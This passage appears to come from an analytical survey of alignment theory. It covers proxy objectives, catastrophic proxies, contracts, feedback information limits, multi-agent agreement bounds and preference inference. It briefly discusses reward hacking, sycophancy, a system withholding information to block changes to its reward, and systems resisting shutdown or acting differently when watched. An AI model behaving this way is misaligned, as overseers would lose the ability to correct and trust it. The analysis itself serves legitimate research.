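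Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. The starting point with 3 units of each attribute meets this condition, but the one with 2 units does not. Given Actual Balance, Theorem 1 immediately implies that full optimisation leaves people worse off.

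This seems to me the right condition, though we don't need a theorem to see why it matters. It depends on whether anything the system could provide would make up for completely losing the omitted attribute. For health or freedom, most people would probably say no. But the result also assumes that the system has enough control over the world to sacrifice the attribute, and that it optimises to the end. It doesn't show how long that takes.

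### Leaving the rest alone, or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the model help. The first requires the system to keep every unmentioned attribute at its present level. The designer can then use true utility as the proxy, with those attributes fixed at their present levels, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. With beauty held at 3, happiness rises to 3.58 and true utility to 6.58. With beauty held at 2, true utility rises from 4 to 6. But the system has to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

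The other remedy is to let a person update the proxy at regular intervals. This alone guarantees nothing, because a system might destroy much beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before anyone can react. In that worst case, the best policy is to switch the system off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the system is efficient, meaning it gives up attributes the proxy omits only as far as the included ones require.

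The person then needs to know each attribute's sensitivity, which is how much true utility changes per unit of resources spent on it. At 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, adding a little beauty takes a quarter of the resources needed to add the same amount of happiness, so beauty is four times as sensitive. If the proxy includes only beauty, the system trades happiness for beauty, and true utility rises from 6 to 6.64 by the time there are 3.32 units of each. The person has to intervene at that point, or the system will keep sacrificing happiness. Theorem 3 shows that a proxy made up of the most sensitive attributes always raises true utility if the changes are small enough. The system must therefore change the world slowly compared with how fast people can respond.

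Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. At each step, the proxy mentions the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves all others unchanged. If U has no increasing returns and C has no decreasing costs, the process converges to the best feasible state, and no proxy needs to be complete.

Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its sensitivity, when people used a proxy because they could not measure everything. A less demanding version requires only that people notice whether things are getting better or worse overall. They stop the system when things get worse and try a new proxy. This version may never reach the best state, and it fails if the damage appears late or the system resists being switched off.

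### Mentioning everything with the wrong weights

A reward model trained on human ratings might respond to every attribute people care about, in which case Theorem 1 does not apply, but it could still give them the wrong weights. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Winter Cross and colleagues study proxies that increase with every attribute but trade them off differently than people do. They consider the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. When the feasible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to a true utility at or below a given level if and only if some state on the frontier has a true utility that low.

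In the happiness and beauty example, the worst states on the frontier have a true utility of 4.25, but it takes a large error to reach them. A proxy that gives happiness twice its proper weight leads to a true utility of 6.47, only 0.17 below the best. Beauty disappears completely only when happiness has at least 19 times its proper weight. So the existence of a bad proxy on this list is little evidence about the effect of a moderate error.

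### A catastrophic proxy always exists

Cross and colleagues also prove a theorem that does not depend on attributes. They imagine researchers who train an agent, compare its value function with the human one, and deploy the agent if the two are similar enough. They ask whether a catastrophic value function could pass this test.

They define an optimiser as a rule that takes a target function, a starting distribution over states and an amount of power, k, and returns a new distribution. When k = 0, the distribution stays the same. More power never lowers the expected value of the target, and as k grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to states where the target is close to its maximum. A proxy is catastrophic if using it as the target makes expected human value fall to its minimum as k grows without limit, for every optimiser and every starting distribution. A weaker version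 requires only that expected human value end up at or below some chosen level.

The simplest example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People assign 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two states in which only one train turns, and 0 to the state in which both turn and crash. If a proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash, maximizing it leads to catastrophe. In a finite world where people consider no state perfect, a single wrong value can always cause such a failure.

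If people do consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of them and at least one more. If 200 out of 1,000 states are perfect, an error rate below 20.1 per cent therefore rules out catastrophic proxies, provided people distinguish at least three levels of value. Bad results are still possible, because a proxy could give the top score to both a perfect state and a disaster, and some optimisers would pick the disaster.

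Theorem 5.1 covers continuous worlds, in which a state is a point with n coordinates between 0 and 1. The human and agent value functions are both continuous and range from 0 to 1. Researchers draw states from a smooth distribution, and the agent passes if the probability that its values differ from the human ones by more than α is below β. The theorem is that for any human value function and any positive α and β, however small, some catastrophic proxy passes.

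A world with one coordinate, x, between 0 and 1, shows how the construction works. The human value of each state is x itself, all states are equally likely, and the test allows errors above 0.1 on fewer than 1 per cent of them. To build the proxy, we start from the human values, raise those below 0.05 to 0.05 and lower those above 0.95 to 0.95. These errors are small enough to pass, and no state now scores 1. We then add a spike of width 0.003 at the worst state, x = 0, where the score rises to 1. A second spike elsewhere drops to 0, so the proxy still has the full range. Together the spikes cover 0.9 per cent of the states, so the proxy passes.

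As in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, the flawed proxy helps if optimisation is weak enough. If the optimiser multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × score), the expected human value rises from 0.5 to 0.95 at k = 50, then falls to 0.47 at k = 160 and 0.002 at k = 300. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of the options. In this example, a quantiliser choosing from the top 5 per cent of states would pick one in the spike about 0.3 per cent of the time.

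The guarantee for proxies whose error is small everywhere does not apply here, because the error, though rare, is as large as possible at x = 0.

#### From "some proxy" to "the proxy we get"

Cross and colleagues do not consider their spiked proxy natural, and they expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned if the test is strict. The theorem shows that some catastrophic proxies can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one.

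To find out how likely a catastrophic proxy is, we need a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Suppose there are 1,000 states, and the best has a human value of 0.9. Training scores every state correctly except one, chosen at random, which gets a random score between 0 and 1. The proxy is catastrophic only if that state is the worst and its score exceeds 0.9, which has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

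If 100 states get random scores instead, one of them will almost certainly score highest, and the system in effect picks a state at random. That state will rarely be the very worst, but it could easily be bad if most states are bad. So serious damage may be likely even though catastrophe in the strict sense is improbable.

Real errors are not random like this. Cross and colleagues consider the assumption that training favours simple functions, but under that assumption the probability of any particular function depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity. They leave the question open.

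The damage also depends on which outputs the errors affect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines training that gradually makes high-scoring outputs more common. If a bad output scores higher than the best one, maximising the proxy can lead the model to produce it. Training may also stall near a bad output with a middling score if the model already produces it more often than the best output, even though the proxy ranks the two correctly.

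### Incomplete contracts

People who sign contracts have long dealt with incomplete specifications. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties plan to renegotiate or let a court decide. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a designer can similarly plan to revise a reward function.

Contract theory also suggests being careful about rewarding what is easy to measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which the tests don't measure. A fixed salary may work better. For an AI system, this can mean weakening or leaving out a reward that the designer could specify well.

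Human contracts also rely on much that nobody writes down, because law and custom in effect add terms to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room with a human worker paid only for doing the same. When a vase is in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it could mean paying for it, losing the job or feeling ashamed.

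They conclude that AI systems will have to learn to predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action. A list of norms would not be enough. Breaking the vase may be right if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, but wrong again if the patients believe the vase is sacred.

The comparison has limits, several of which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. A court can fine a worker, but it is unclear what the equivalent would be for a machine. A built-in penalty for predicted disapproval avoids that problem, but the prediction is another learned objective and may be wrong. Communities also disagree, and some condemn things they should not.

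Renegotiation is also a problem. A worker may demand payment for agreeing to new terms, and a capable system that optimises its current reward could have a reason to prevent changes to that reward, for instance by withholding information from the designer. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that such systems might have to be "bought out", or that a system uncertain about its reward might value human corrections. Finally, renegotiation and damages work best when the parties survive the first mistake and can afford to repair it, so they cannot remedy an irreversible catastrophe.

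### The Specification Trap

Spizzirri thinks planned revisions do not go far enough. *The Specification Trap* adds two premises to Hume's point that facts alone do not entail what ought to be. The first is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The second is that a capable system changes the world so much that the concepts in its specification no longer fit it.

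Consent is Spizzirri's best example. A designer requires an assistant to get explicit approval before any important action. The assistant then becomes part of its users' lives, and they approve things they would have refused from a stranger. The assistant has met the requirement, but the designer had no concept of consent obtained through an artificial relationship, and more data about explicit approval would not supply one.

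Spizzirri argues that the usual solutions undermine each other. Learning values from behaviour is harder if the behaviour reflects conflicting values. Keeping several objectives avoids forcing them onto a single scale, but their meanings may change. Collecting new data doesn't help if people still describe it in the old terms.

Spizzirri blames closure, which can take four forms, namely fixed parameters, a fixed objective, the end of meaningful human oversight, and fixed concepts. A system counts as closed if both its objective and its concepts are fixed, even if its parameters keep changing. Regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri wants the values of autonomous systems to develop continuously through interaction with people, but accepts that a closed specification is often good enough for limited tools under outside supervision.

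The objection to retraining seems too strong. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the proxy is fixed between updates, but regular updates still guarantee improvement if the system is efficient and changes the world slowly enough. The model's list of attributes never changes, however, so it doesn't account for new concepts. Spizzirri's argument is therefore strongest in cases like consent, where people would first have to notice that something is missing from the list.

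A fixed text can also stay current by referring to the changing world, as the rule about the last speed-limit sign does. Berlin's premise does not show that a specification must be incomplete. Spizzirri points out that a system still has to choose between incomparable options, but the specification can permit either, as the hospital's triage rule could.

Spizzirri concedes that values that keep developing might drift away from human ones, and that people might manipulate the values. Spizzirri replies that observers can study and correct this development, as they do with children. That is less reassuring for a system that acts faster than its observers or behaves differently when they are watching.

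Someone also has to decide which changes count as improvements. If they follow a fixed rule, the specification is closed again at a higher level. If the rule can change too, someone must judge when it has changed for the worse. Spizzirri raises a similar problem about oversight, which is itself a specification that could close, but doesn't solve it. Spizzirri also admits that the strongest objection to the paper is that "open specification" may only name a solution nobody has yet found.

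## How much people can tell a system about their values

Revising a specification works only if people can tell the system what is wrong with it, and each answer they give carries limited information. Wenjun Cao, an independent researcher, argues that this limit sets a minimum error rate for the system that more data cannot lower. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that people and AI systems would have to exchange far too much information to agree on all human values.

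### From values to feedback

In *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025), information about what people want passes through two stages. A person with a true objective, U, first forms a judgement, H, in a given context, such as a question and a chatbot's answer to it. The person then expresses that judgement as feedback, Y, perhaps by clicking "thumbs up". The system sees the context and the feedback, but not the judgement.

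Each stage has a capacity, which is the most mutual information it can carry. A person might privately sort answers into eight grades, which can carry 3 bits. But if the app offers only "thumbs up" and "thumbs down", the feedback carries at most 1 bit. An app with an eight-point scale does no better if the person can only tell good answers from bad ones. By the data processing inequality, the feedback can't contain more information about the true objective than the smaller of the two capacities.

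Cao thinks judgement is often the stage with the lower capacity, and cites psychology research on how people simplify problems to save mental effort. But the paper measures neither stage's capacity, so the figure of 2 bits per judgement used below is only an illustration.

### Fano's inequality

Suppose the true objective is one of 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely candidates. Identifying it takes 20 bits of information. If one judgement supplies 2 bits, 18 bits of uncertainty remain. Fano's inequality then gives a minimum chance of choosing the wrong candidate.

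The system makes its best guess, which is wrong with probability e. Someone who knows the true objective could describe it to a colleague who knows the feedback and the guess by first saying whether the guess is right, which takes at most 1 bit. Only if the guess is wrong does the colleague need more information, and another 20 bits are enough to identify the correct candidate. The description therefore takes at most 1 + 20e bits on average. It has to remove 18 bits of uncertainty, so 1 + 20e is at least 18, and e is at least 0.85.

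For K equally likely candidates and feedback that contains I bits about the right one, the general formula is

e ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ K.

The true error rate can be much higher than this floor. If the feedback is a choice among four options, the system can make only four different guesses, so it is right at most four times in a million. To get close to the floor, the feedback would have to identify a single candidate and be correct about 13 per cent of the time, which also averages 2 bits.

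But a system may not need to find the exact candidate. Cao therefore multiplies the error probability by the smallest loss that a wrong candidate can cause. In the example this loss is 1, so every wrong candidate is a total failure. In another of Cao's cases, the system has to rank items the way a person would, and the loss is the fraction of pairs it puts in the wrong order. Ten items have 3.6 million possible rankings and 45 pairs, and the closest wrong ranking gets only one pair wrong. With 2 bits of feedback, the floor on the loss is 0.86/45, or about 2 per cent of pairs, so the formula rules out a perfect ranking but still allows a very good one.

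### Many answers about one objective

Cao proves that the floor does not depend on the number of labels in the training data, and concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the risk. The proof is correct, but Cao assumes that each label comes with a new objective, drawn independently of the rest. The result therefore covers only a system that receives one response about the objective it has to serve, and whose other training data are about other objectives.

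A waiter who has taken a million orders still has to hear what the next customer wants. If customers' tastes are unrelated, and the next customer's order contains 20 bits of information but he mumbles so the waiter catches only 2, the earlier orders can't supply the other 18.

The result changes if people judge the same objective repeatedly. Suppose each judgement has its own independent errors and can supply up to 2 bits. Then n judgements can supply up to 2n bits, and the floor becomes 1 − (2n + 1)/20:

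| Judgements of the same objective | Most information they can supply | Floor on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 85% |
| 3 | 6 bits | 65% |
| 5 | 10 bits | 45% |
| 9 | 18 bits | 5% |
| 10 | 20 bits | none |

Ten judgements can also be enough in practice if the questions are good. We can number the candidates in binary and let each judgement reveal two of the twenty digits, so that ten judgements identify the objective exactly.

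Real answers are noisier. A yes-or-no answer that is correct 90 per cent of the time supplies about 0.53 bits, so 20 bits require at least 38 answers. A crude method that asks about each digit eleven times and takes the majority answer uses 220 answers and gets all twenty digits right more than 99 per cent of the time.

A weaker version of Cao's claim holds. If a person forms one judgement and then merely repeats it, the repetitions add no information about the objective. Someone who can't tell red from green will not sort apples any better by sorting them ten times. Likewise, if a group of raters all overlook a slow-acting poison, more ratings from them won't reveal it. This supports Cao's practical advice to measure how much information feedback carries and improve the way systems collect it.

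### What follows for reward models

Developers train a reward model on many ratings and use it to score new answers. If the raters share an objective, all their ratings are evidence about it, so the floor for a single response does not apply. The limit is the total information in the ratings, as in the bound on message length, and that total can grow with every rating.

The total may still be hard to collect. The toy case of a safe reward function required at least 2.3 billion bits. If each rater supplies one new bit every ten seconds, 1,000 raters working eight hours a day would need more than two years. This assumes that no rating repeats what the system could have inferred from the others. In practice many ratings would, but a task with so much repetition would also need fewer bits.

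Cao's floor applies to whatever is peculiar to one person. Suppose that 16 of the 20 bits are the same for everyone and that the system has learned them from earlier users. Only 16 candidates remain for a new user, and a single 2-bit judgement lowers the floor to 25 per cent. After two such judgements there is no floor. The independence assumption rules out this kind of learning because it implies that earlier users reveal nothing about the next one.

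### The ceiling

Cao combines the floor with an upper limit on the error, taken from a branch of learning theory called PAC-Bayes. Such a limit says how much worse a trained model can be on new cases than on its training cases. It depends on how far training has moved the model away from a prior fixed in advance, as measured by KL divergence. With m labels, the extra error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

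√((KL + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

This normally shrinks as the data grow. For example, a learner that picks one of a million reward models has a KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, the unit used in this formula. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, its error on new cases is at most 3 percentage points higher than on the training cases.

To connect this bound to human judgement, Cao proves that the average KL divergence is at most m times the capacity, plus some other terms. But m then appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the bound, so it cancels out. With a capacity of 2 bits, the bound allows up to 0.83 of extra error, however many labels there are. The training error in Cao's setting averages at least 0.85 in our example, which brings the bound on total error to at least 1.68. Since error can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't rule out any level of error.

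Cao also suggests that once people's answers have conveyed all they can, further training fits the raters' quirks, and that this may help explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users. A model trained hard on ratings could plausibly learn that raters like flattery, but this doesn't require a small capacity. A rater who writes long, informative comments can like flattery too, and Cao's own limit on the useful information in a data set rises with every label.

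### A conversation among many agents

Several people may also have to agree with one another, which takes further communication. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. If the objectives were helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty, refusal and privacy, for instance, M would be 5.

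An objective is a function that gives each of D possible states of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents don't know which state is the real one. Each agent starts with its own prior and has private information that rules out some states. The agents send each other messages, such as their current estimates of the score, and update their beliefs on what they hear. They have reached agreement when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ.

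The model builds on a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which says that two rational agents with the same prior must have equal estimates if those estimates are common knowledge between them. In 2005 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out how many messages such agents need to exchange to approximately agree. Nayebi extends this to many objectives and to agents with different priors. The distance between two priors, ν, is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign. If one agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to a drug being harmful and another assigns 0.4, the distance is 0.2 for "harmful" plus 0.2 for "harmless", or 0.4.

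This setting differs from specifying values in two ways. First, all the agents use the same scoring function and disagree only about the state of the world. Two people who disagree about whether a white lie is harmful fit the model only if a fact about the world would settle the disagreement, such as how the person who hears the lie would feel. The model therefore assumes much of what a specification has to convey. Second, agents can agree and be wrong. If a food additive is toxic but nobody has any evidence of this, they may agree immediately that it is safe.

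### The minimum cost of agreement

Nayebi's general lower bound is that for some objectives and priors, the agents must exchange at least on the order of

M × N² × log₂(1/ε) bits,

whatever method of communication they use and however much computing power they have. "On the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor. With that factor set to 1 and ε = 1/1024, so that the logarithm is 10, the results are:

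| Objectives (M) | Agents (N) | Bits | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5,000 | 625 bytes |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 1.25 kilobytes |
| 5 | 20 | 20,000 | 2.5 kilobytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 million | 125 kilobytes |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 billion | 125 megabytes |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 billion | 125 megabytes |

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

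An earlier version of the paper, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), proves the bound with an example in which each agent has a private number and the objective depends on their sum. If two agents' numbers are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, each agent expects the other's number to be 0.5, so their estimates of the sum at first differ by as much as their numbers do. The estimates reliably come within ε of each other only when each agent knows the other's number to within about ε, which takes about log₂(1/ε) bits in each direction. Each objective has its own private numbers, so what the agents learn about one doesn't help with the others, and the total number of bits is proportional to M.

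For more than two agents, the proof adds up the bits needed for every pair, and the number of pairs grows with N². This step seems to be wrong, because one message can serve many pairs. Suppose 1,000 agents choose one agent as a hub. Each sends the hub its private number, using 21 bits. The hub adds up the numbers and sends everyone the total, using another 21 bits per agent. Any two agents' estimates of the sum then agree to within 1/1024. For 100 objectives this takes about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, instead of the billion bits in the table, and the difference increases with the number of agents. The number of bits needed in this example therefore grows only slightly faster than N. Some other set of objectives might require N², but the example doesn't show that.

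The factor M is valid for unrelated objectives, but real objectives overlap. For example, people who have agreed on how honest an answer is already mostly agree on how misleading it is. The same assumption that objectives are independent makes the minimum for a safe reward function so large.

Nayebi also proves two higher bounds for narrower classes of conversation. In one class, the agents' final beliefs must be closer together than their priors were. This requirement adds ν to the logarithm. Since ν is at most 1 in that theorem, the 10 in our example becomes at most 11.

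The other bound grows with the number of states, D. It covers conversations in which the agents first work out a common prior by a particular set of equations, and in which no single bit changes the relative likelihood of two states by more than a fixed factor. The minimum is on the order of M × N² × (Dν + log₂(1/ε)) bits. With 20 yes-or-no features describing the world, there are about a million states, and ten agents (N) with five objectives (M) and a prior distance (ν) of 0.1 need 52 million bits, or 6.6 megabytes. With 40 features they need 6.9 terabytes, and with 300 the task is hopeless. But D does not appear in the bound that covers every kind of conversation, so agents who can agree in some other way may need far fewer bits.

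### How agents can reach agreement

Nayebi gives an algorithm that always succeeds eventually. The agents take the objectives one at a time and go through two phases for each.

In the first phase, the agents pass their estimates around a network until their beliefs are compatible with a single common prior. As long as they disagree, some agent will receive a surprising message and rule out more states at least once in every round of about N messages. Each of the N agents can narrow down a list of D states at most D − 1 times, so this phase takes on the order of N²D messages.

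In the second phase, the agents adopt the common prior and continue exchanging estimates until these are within ε of each other. The estimates now move up and down like a random walk, in steps of about ε. Because they have to stay between 0 and 1, this phase ends too. For all M objectives together, the algorithm takes on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

The exponents are large partly because the algorithm divides up the permitted failure probability. To keep the total below δ, it allows each objective only δ/M and each pair of agents only about 1/N² of that, and the amount of communication in the second phase depends on the square of this small number. Nayebi proves that the same formula holds if, instead of sending precise numbers, the agents only say whether their estimate is high, medium or low, which takes 2 bits.

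With ten agents, five objectives, a million states and ε = δ = 0.1, the first term is about 500 million messages and the second is 12.5 trillion, again ignoring constant factors. The general lower bound for the same case is about 1,700 bits. Nayebi describes the lower and upper bounds as closely matched "up to polynomial terms", but those terms account for nearly all of the communication here. Doubling the number of agents multiplies the second term by 128. Using these results to set a safety threshold, as Nayebi suggests, would require knowing where between these bounds the true amount of communication lies.

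#### Agents with limited computing power

So far the agents could do any calculation instantly. Nayebi also considers agents that must estimate each other's beliefs by sampling and whose messages are noisy. They still reach agreement, but the algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the number of states.

In one of Nayebi's examples, two agents with a common prior discuss a single objective, with ε and δ both equal to 1/2. Their conversation must also be hard for an observer to distinguish from one between perfect reasoners. The number of steps the algorithm then needs has 19 trillion digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

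The huge number is what one method requires, and other methods may need less. With ε = 1/2, an agent whose estimate is 0.3 already counts as agreeing with one whose estimate is 0.7. Two people could easily get that close. Nayebi offers the algorithms only as proof that agreement is possible, not as advice on how to reach it, so the number is a poor guide to how hard alignment is.

### Rare states and reward hacking

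Nayebi proves a minimum number of samples for methods based on sampling. If two priors differ only in a rare state with probability ν, an agent has to draw about 1/ν samples before that state is likely to appear. Nayebi then sets ν to e⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of states, so the number of samples grows exponentially with D, and concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable". Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer did not want, as the boat that circled around the targets did.

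The conclusion does not follow from the theorem alone. With only 1,000 states, e⁻ᴰ is about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1, two priors this close give expected scores that differ by less than 10⁻⁴³⁴. Private evidence could still make the rare state seem likely to one agent, but this will practically never happen if states occur as often as the priors predict. The definition of agreement allows a failure probability of δ, which is vastly larger. So the agents can agree without finding the difference between their priors, even though finding it may take an astronomical number of samples.

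Rare states matter more when an attacker or an optimiser seeks them out, but Nayebi's agents only exchange messages and update their beliefs. Nayebi advises developers to concentrate their tests on the states where a mistake would be most harmful, and to use adversarial methods to find them, instead of trying to cover all states equally. This advice makes good sense if we add an attacker or optimiser that seeks out errors.

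### Does a growing cost make agreement impossible?

Nayebi calls the general lower bound a no-free-lunch principle. The bound is about how much communication is needed, unlike the classic no-free-lunch theorem, which is about learning. According to Nayebi, it shows that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable".

However, a communication requirement that grows in proportion to M does not make the task impossible. If people had 1,000 separate values, the minimum for ten agents would be the 125 kilobytes in the table. Nayebi gets exponential growth by letting the number of objectives grow as fast as the number of states, up to one objective per state. With 300 features, that would require an infeasible amount of communication. But this case, like the counting argument, assumes a labelling with no pattern, and human values have patterns.

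Nayebi defends the idealised agents by arguing that if alignment is hard even for perfect reasoners with noiseless messages, it can only be harder for people. But the theorem combines the best possible agents with the worst possible objectives, so it shows only that some objectives are this hard to agree on, and human objectives may not be among them. People can also settle a question in ways the model leaves out, such as accepting the result of a vote or deferring to a doctor, even if they still disagree privately.

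This matters most for N, the number of people. A system that serves many people doesn't need them to agree. In the scheme for allocating donated food, the participants voted without having to persuade one another. If each of eight billion people reported a score for 100 objectives, using 10 bits per score, the reports would take up one terabyte. If the total grew with N² instead, it would be eight billion terabytes. The system could not determine from the reports alone how to weigh one person's scores against another's, but that is a question of fairness that more messages would not necessarily settle.

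#### Fewer objectives

Nayebi's main recommendation, repeated in a talk in June 2026, is to choose a small set of objectives that people can agree on. The advice is reasonable for a coding assistant, which can do its job without a position on most moral questions. It is riskier for a system with more power, because the theorem measures the communication needed to include an objective but not the harm from leaving one out. As the example with happiness and beauty showed, a strong optimiser may sacrifice whatever its proxy omits. In the table, ten agents must communicate 1,000 more bits in total for each additional objective, which is a small amount if that objective is health.

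The case for setting priorities is much stronger. People who have time for only a few thousand answers should use them on the questions where a mistake would do the most damage. A designer of self-driving cars should ask how much room to give a child on a bicycle before asking which route is most scenic. Nayebi also recommends delegating decisions and revealing objectives as they become relevant, instead of specifying everything at the start. This can save a lot of work, because most situations that a full specification would have to cover never arise.

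In follow-up work, Nayebi proposes a small set meant to ensure corrigibility, which roughly means that a system lets people correct it or switch it off. Such a set can be short because it only points to people's values, as "do only what this person would approve of" does. People therefore still have to communicate much about their values later, and each correction must give the system enough information to work out what they want instead.

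## Inferring what people want from what they do

Asking people about their values takes time, and a system could avoid much of this questioning by watching what they do. This approach faces two mathematical obstacles, both of which researchers call "no free lunch". The first is that a learner cannot generalise from the cases it has seen to new ones without prior assumptions. The second is that if people make mistakes, even a complete record of their behaviour is consistent with opposite accounts of what they want.

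### The classic theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known no-free-lunch theorem in 1997. It concerns algorithms that search for a good option by trying options one at a time and observing their scores. As *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) restates it, any two such algorithms that never try an option twice perform equally well on average over all possible ways of assigning scores to the options.

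Suppose a doctor has three drugs, each of which either works for a patient or doesn't. That makes eight possible cases. The doctor tries one drug at a time until one works. Whatever the order, the first drug tried works in four of the eight cases, the second is the first to work in two, the third is the first to work in one, and no drug works in the remaining case. Choosing the next drug based on earlier failures doesn't help, because each untried drug works in half of the cases that remain.

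The same holds for learning from examples. If drugs 1 and 2 have worked, drug 3 works in one of the two remaining possibilities and fails in the other, so predicting another success is no better than predicting a failure. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) applies this to cross-validation, the standard practice of holding back some data and choosing the method that predicts it best. Averaged over all possible problems, choosing the method that predicts the held-back data worst works just as well on new cases.

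The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn evenly from all possible ones. Igel and Toussaint make this precise in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If every problem in a set is equally likely, all algorithms do equally well exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the scores among the options always gives another problem in the set.

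Suppose drug 2 is a stronger version of drug 1 and works whenever drug 1 does. Drug 2 then works in four of the six remaining possibilities and drug 1 in only two, so the doctor should start with drug 2. The set is not closed, because swapping the results of the two drugs can produce a case we have ruled out. Closed sets are rare. With five drugs there are about 4.3 billion sets of possibilities, and only 63 of the non-empty ones are closed. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form a closed set.

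Wolpert replies that we must know how real problems are distributed, not just that they are unevenly distributed. A doctor who wrongly believes that drug 1 is stronger will start with the drug that works in two cases out of six. Every algorithm again does equally well if we average over all possible probability distributions instead of all possible problems.

A learner therefore needs a prior that suits the world. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare the role of a prior in learning to that of axioms in deduction. They favour a prior based on Occam's razor, which gives higher probability to explanations with shorter programs. Wolpert considers this one more assumption, though making it is consistent with the theorem.

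The classic theorem thus gives little support to Young's conjecture that no finite learning process can fully capture a concept like harm. It averages over the patternless labellings of the counting argument, but human values have patterns. More data can also solve the doctor's problem, since trying all three drugs shows which ones work.

### Two unknowns behind every choice

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume that people act optimally apart from random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The student probably underestimated the work. An algorithm that doesn't allow for this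 might infer that the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and missing them.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of two unknowns. The reward function, R, represents what the person wants. The planner, p, represents everything that leads from wants to actions, including skill, false beliefs and biases. It is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees only the policy, π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

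Consider a person who has to pick A or B and likes one of them better. There are four possible planners:

| Planner | Choice if the person likes A better | Choice if the person likes B better |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A | B |
| Perverse | B | A |
| Always picks A | A | A |
| Always picks B | B | B |

If the person picks A, four of the eight pairs are compatible with the choice. The person may be rational and prefer A, may be perverse and prefer B, or may always pick A and prefer either one. If all eight pairs were equally likely beforehand, the person is still as likely to prefer B as A, so the choice provides no information about the preference.

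Theorem 1 generalises this. For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives, like the one that always picks A. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, and it is valid if any function can be a planner.

The problem doesn't affect a system that only has to predict or imitate people, because all compatible pairs predict the same behaviour. It matters for a system meant to help people do better than they would by themselves, because that system has to determine whether the student wanted to miss the deadline.

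### Half of the worst possible loss

A system that cannot identify the reward function might still look for a policy that does reasonably well whatever people want. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) to argue that this fails too.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. The robot could ignore the shower and bake cakes instead, but it cannot rule out that the sensor is correct in the shower and faulty when it bakes cakes. A policy's regret is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would. Its worst-case regret is its regret under the least favourable true reward function and sensor fault. If every reward function and every fault is possible, each policy's worst-case regret is at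 least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each true reward function with its mirror image, in which a reward of r becomes 1 − r. For any sensor fault, some other fault makes the mirror image produce the same readings, so the robot behaves the same way in both cases. Over ten steps, the robot's true rewards in the two cases add up to 10.

Suppose each step of baking is worth 1 and each step in the shower is worth 0, or the reverse. A robot that bakes for ten steps has a regret of 0 in the first case and 10 in the second. If it spends five steps on each activity, its regret is 5 in both cases, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a policy that alternates between two states loses half of the attainable value.

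Armstrong and Mindermann apply the theorem to an observer who knows nothing about the planner and so can't rule out any reward function. The theorem is correct, but it is a worst-case result. It treats the true reward function and its opposite as equally possible, although hardly anyone believes that people want the opposite of everything they pursue.

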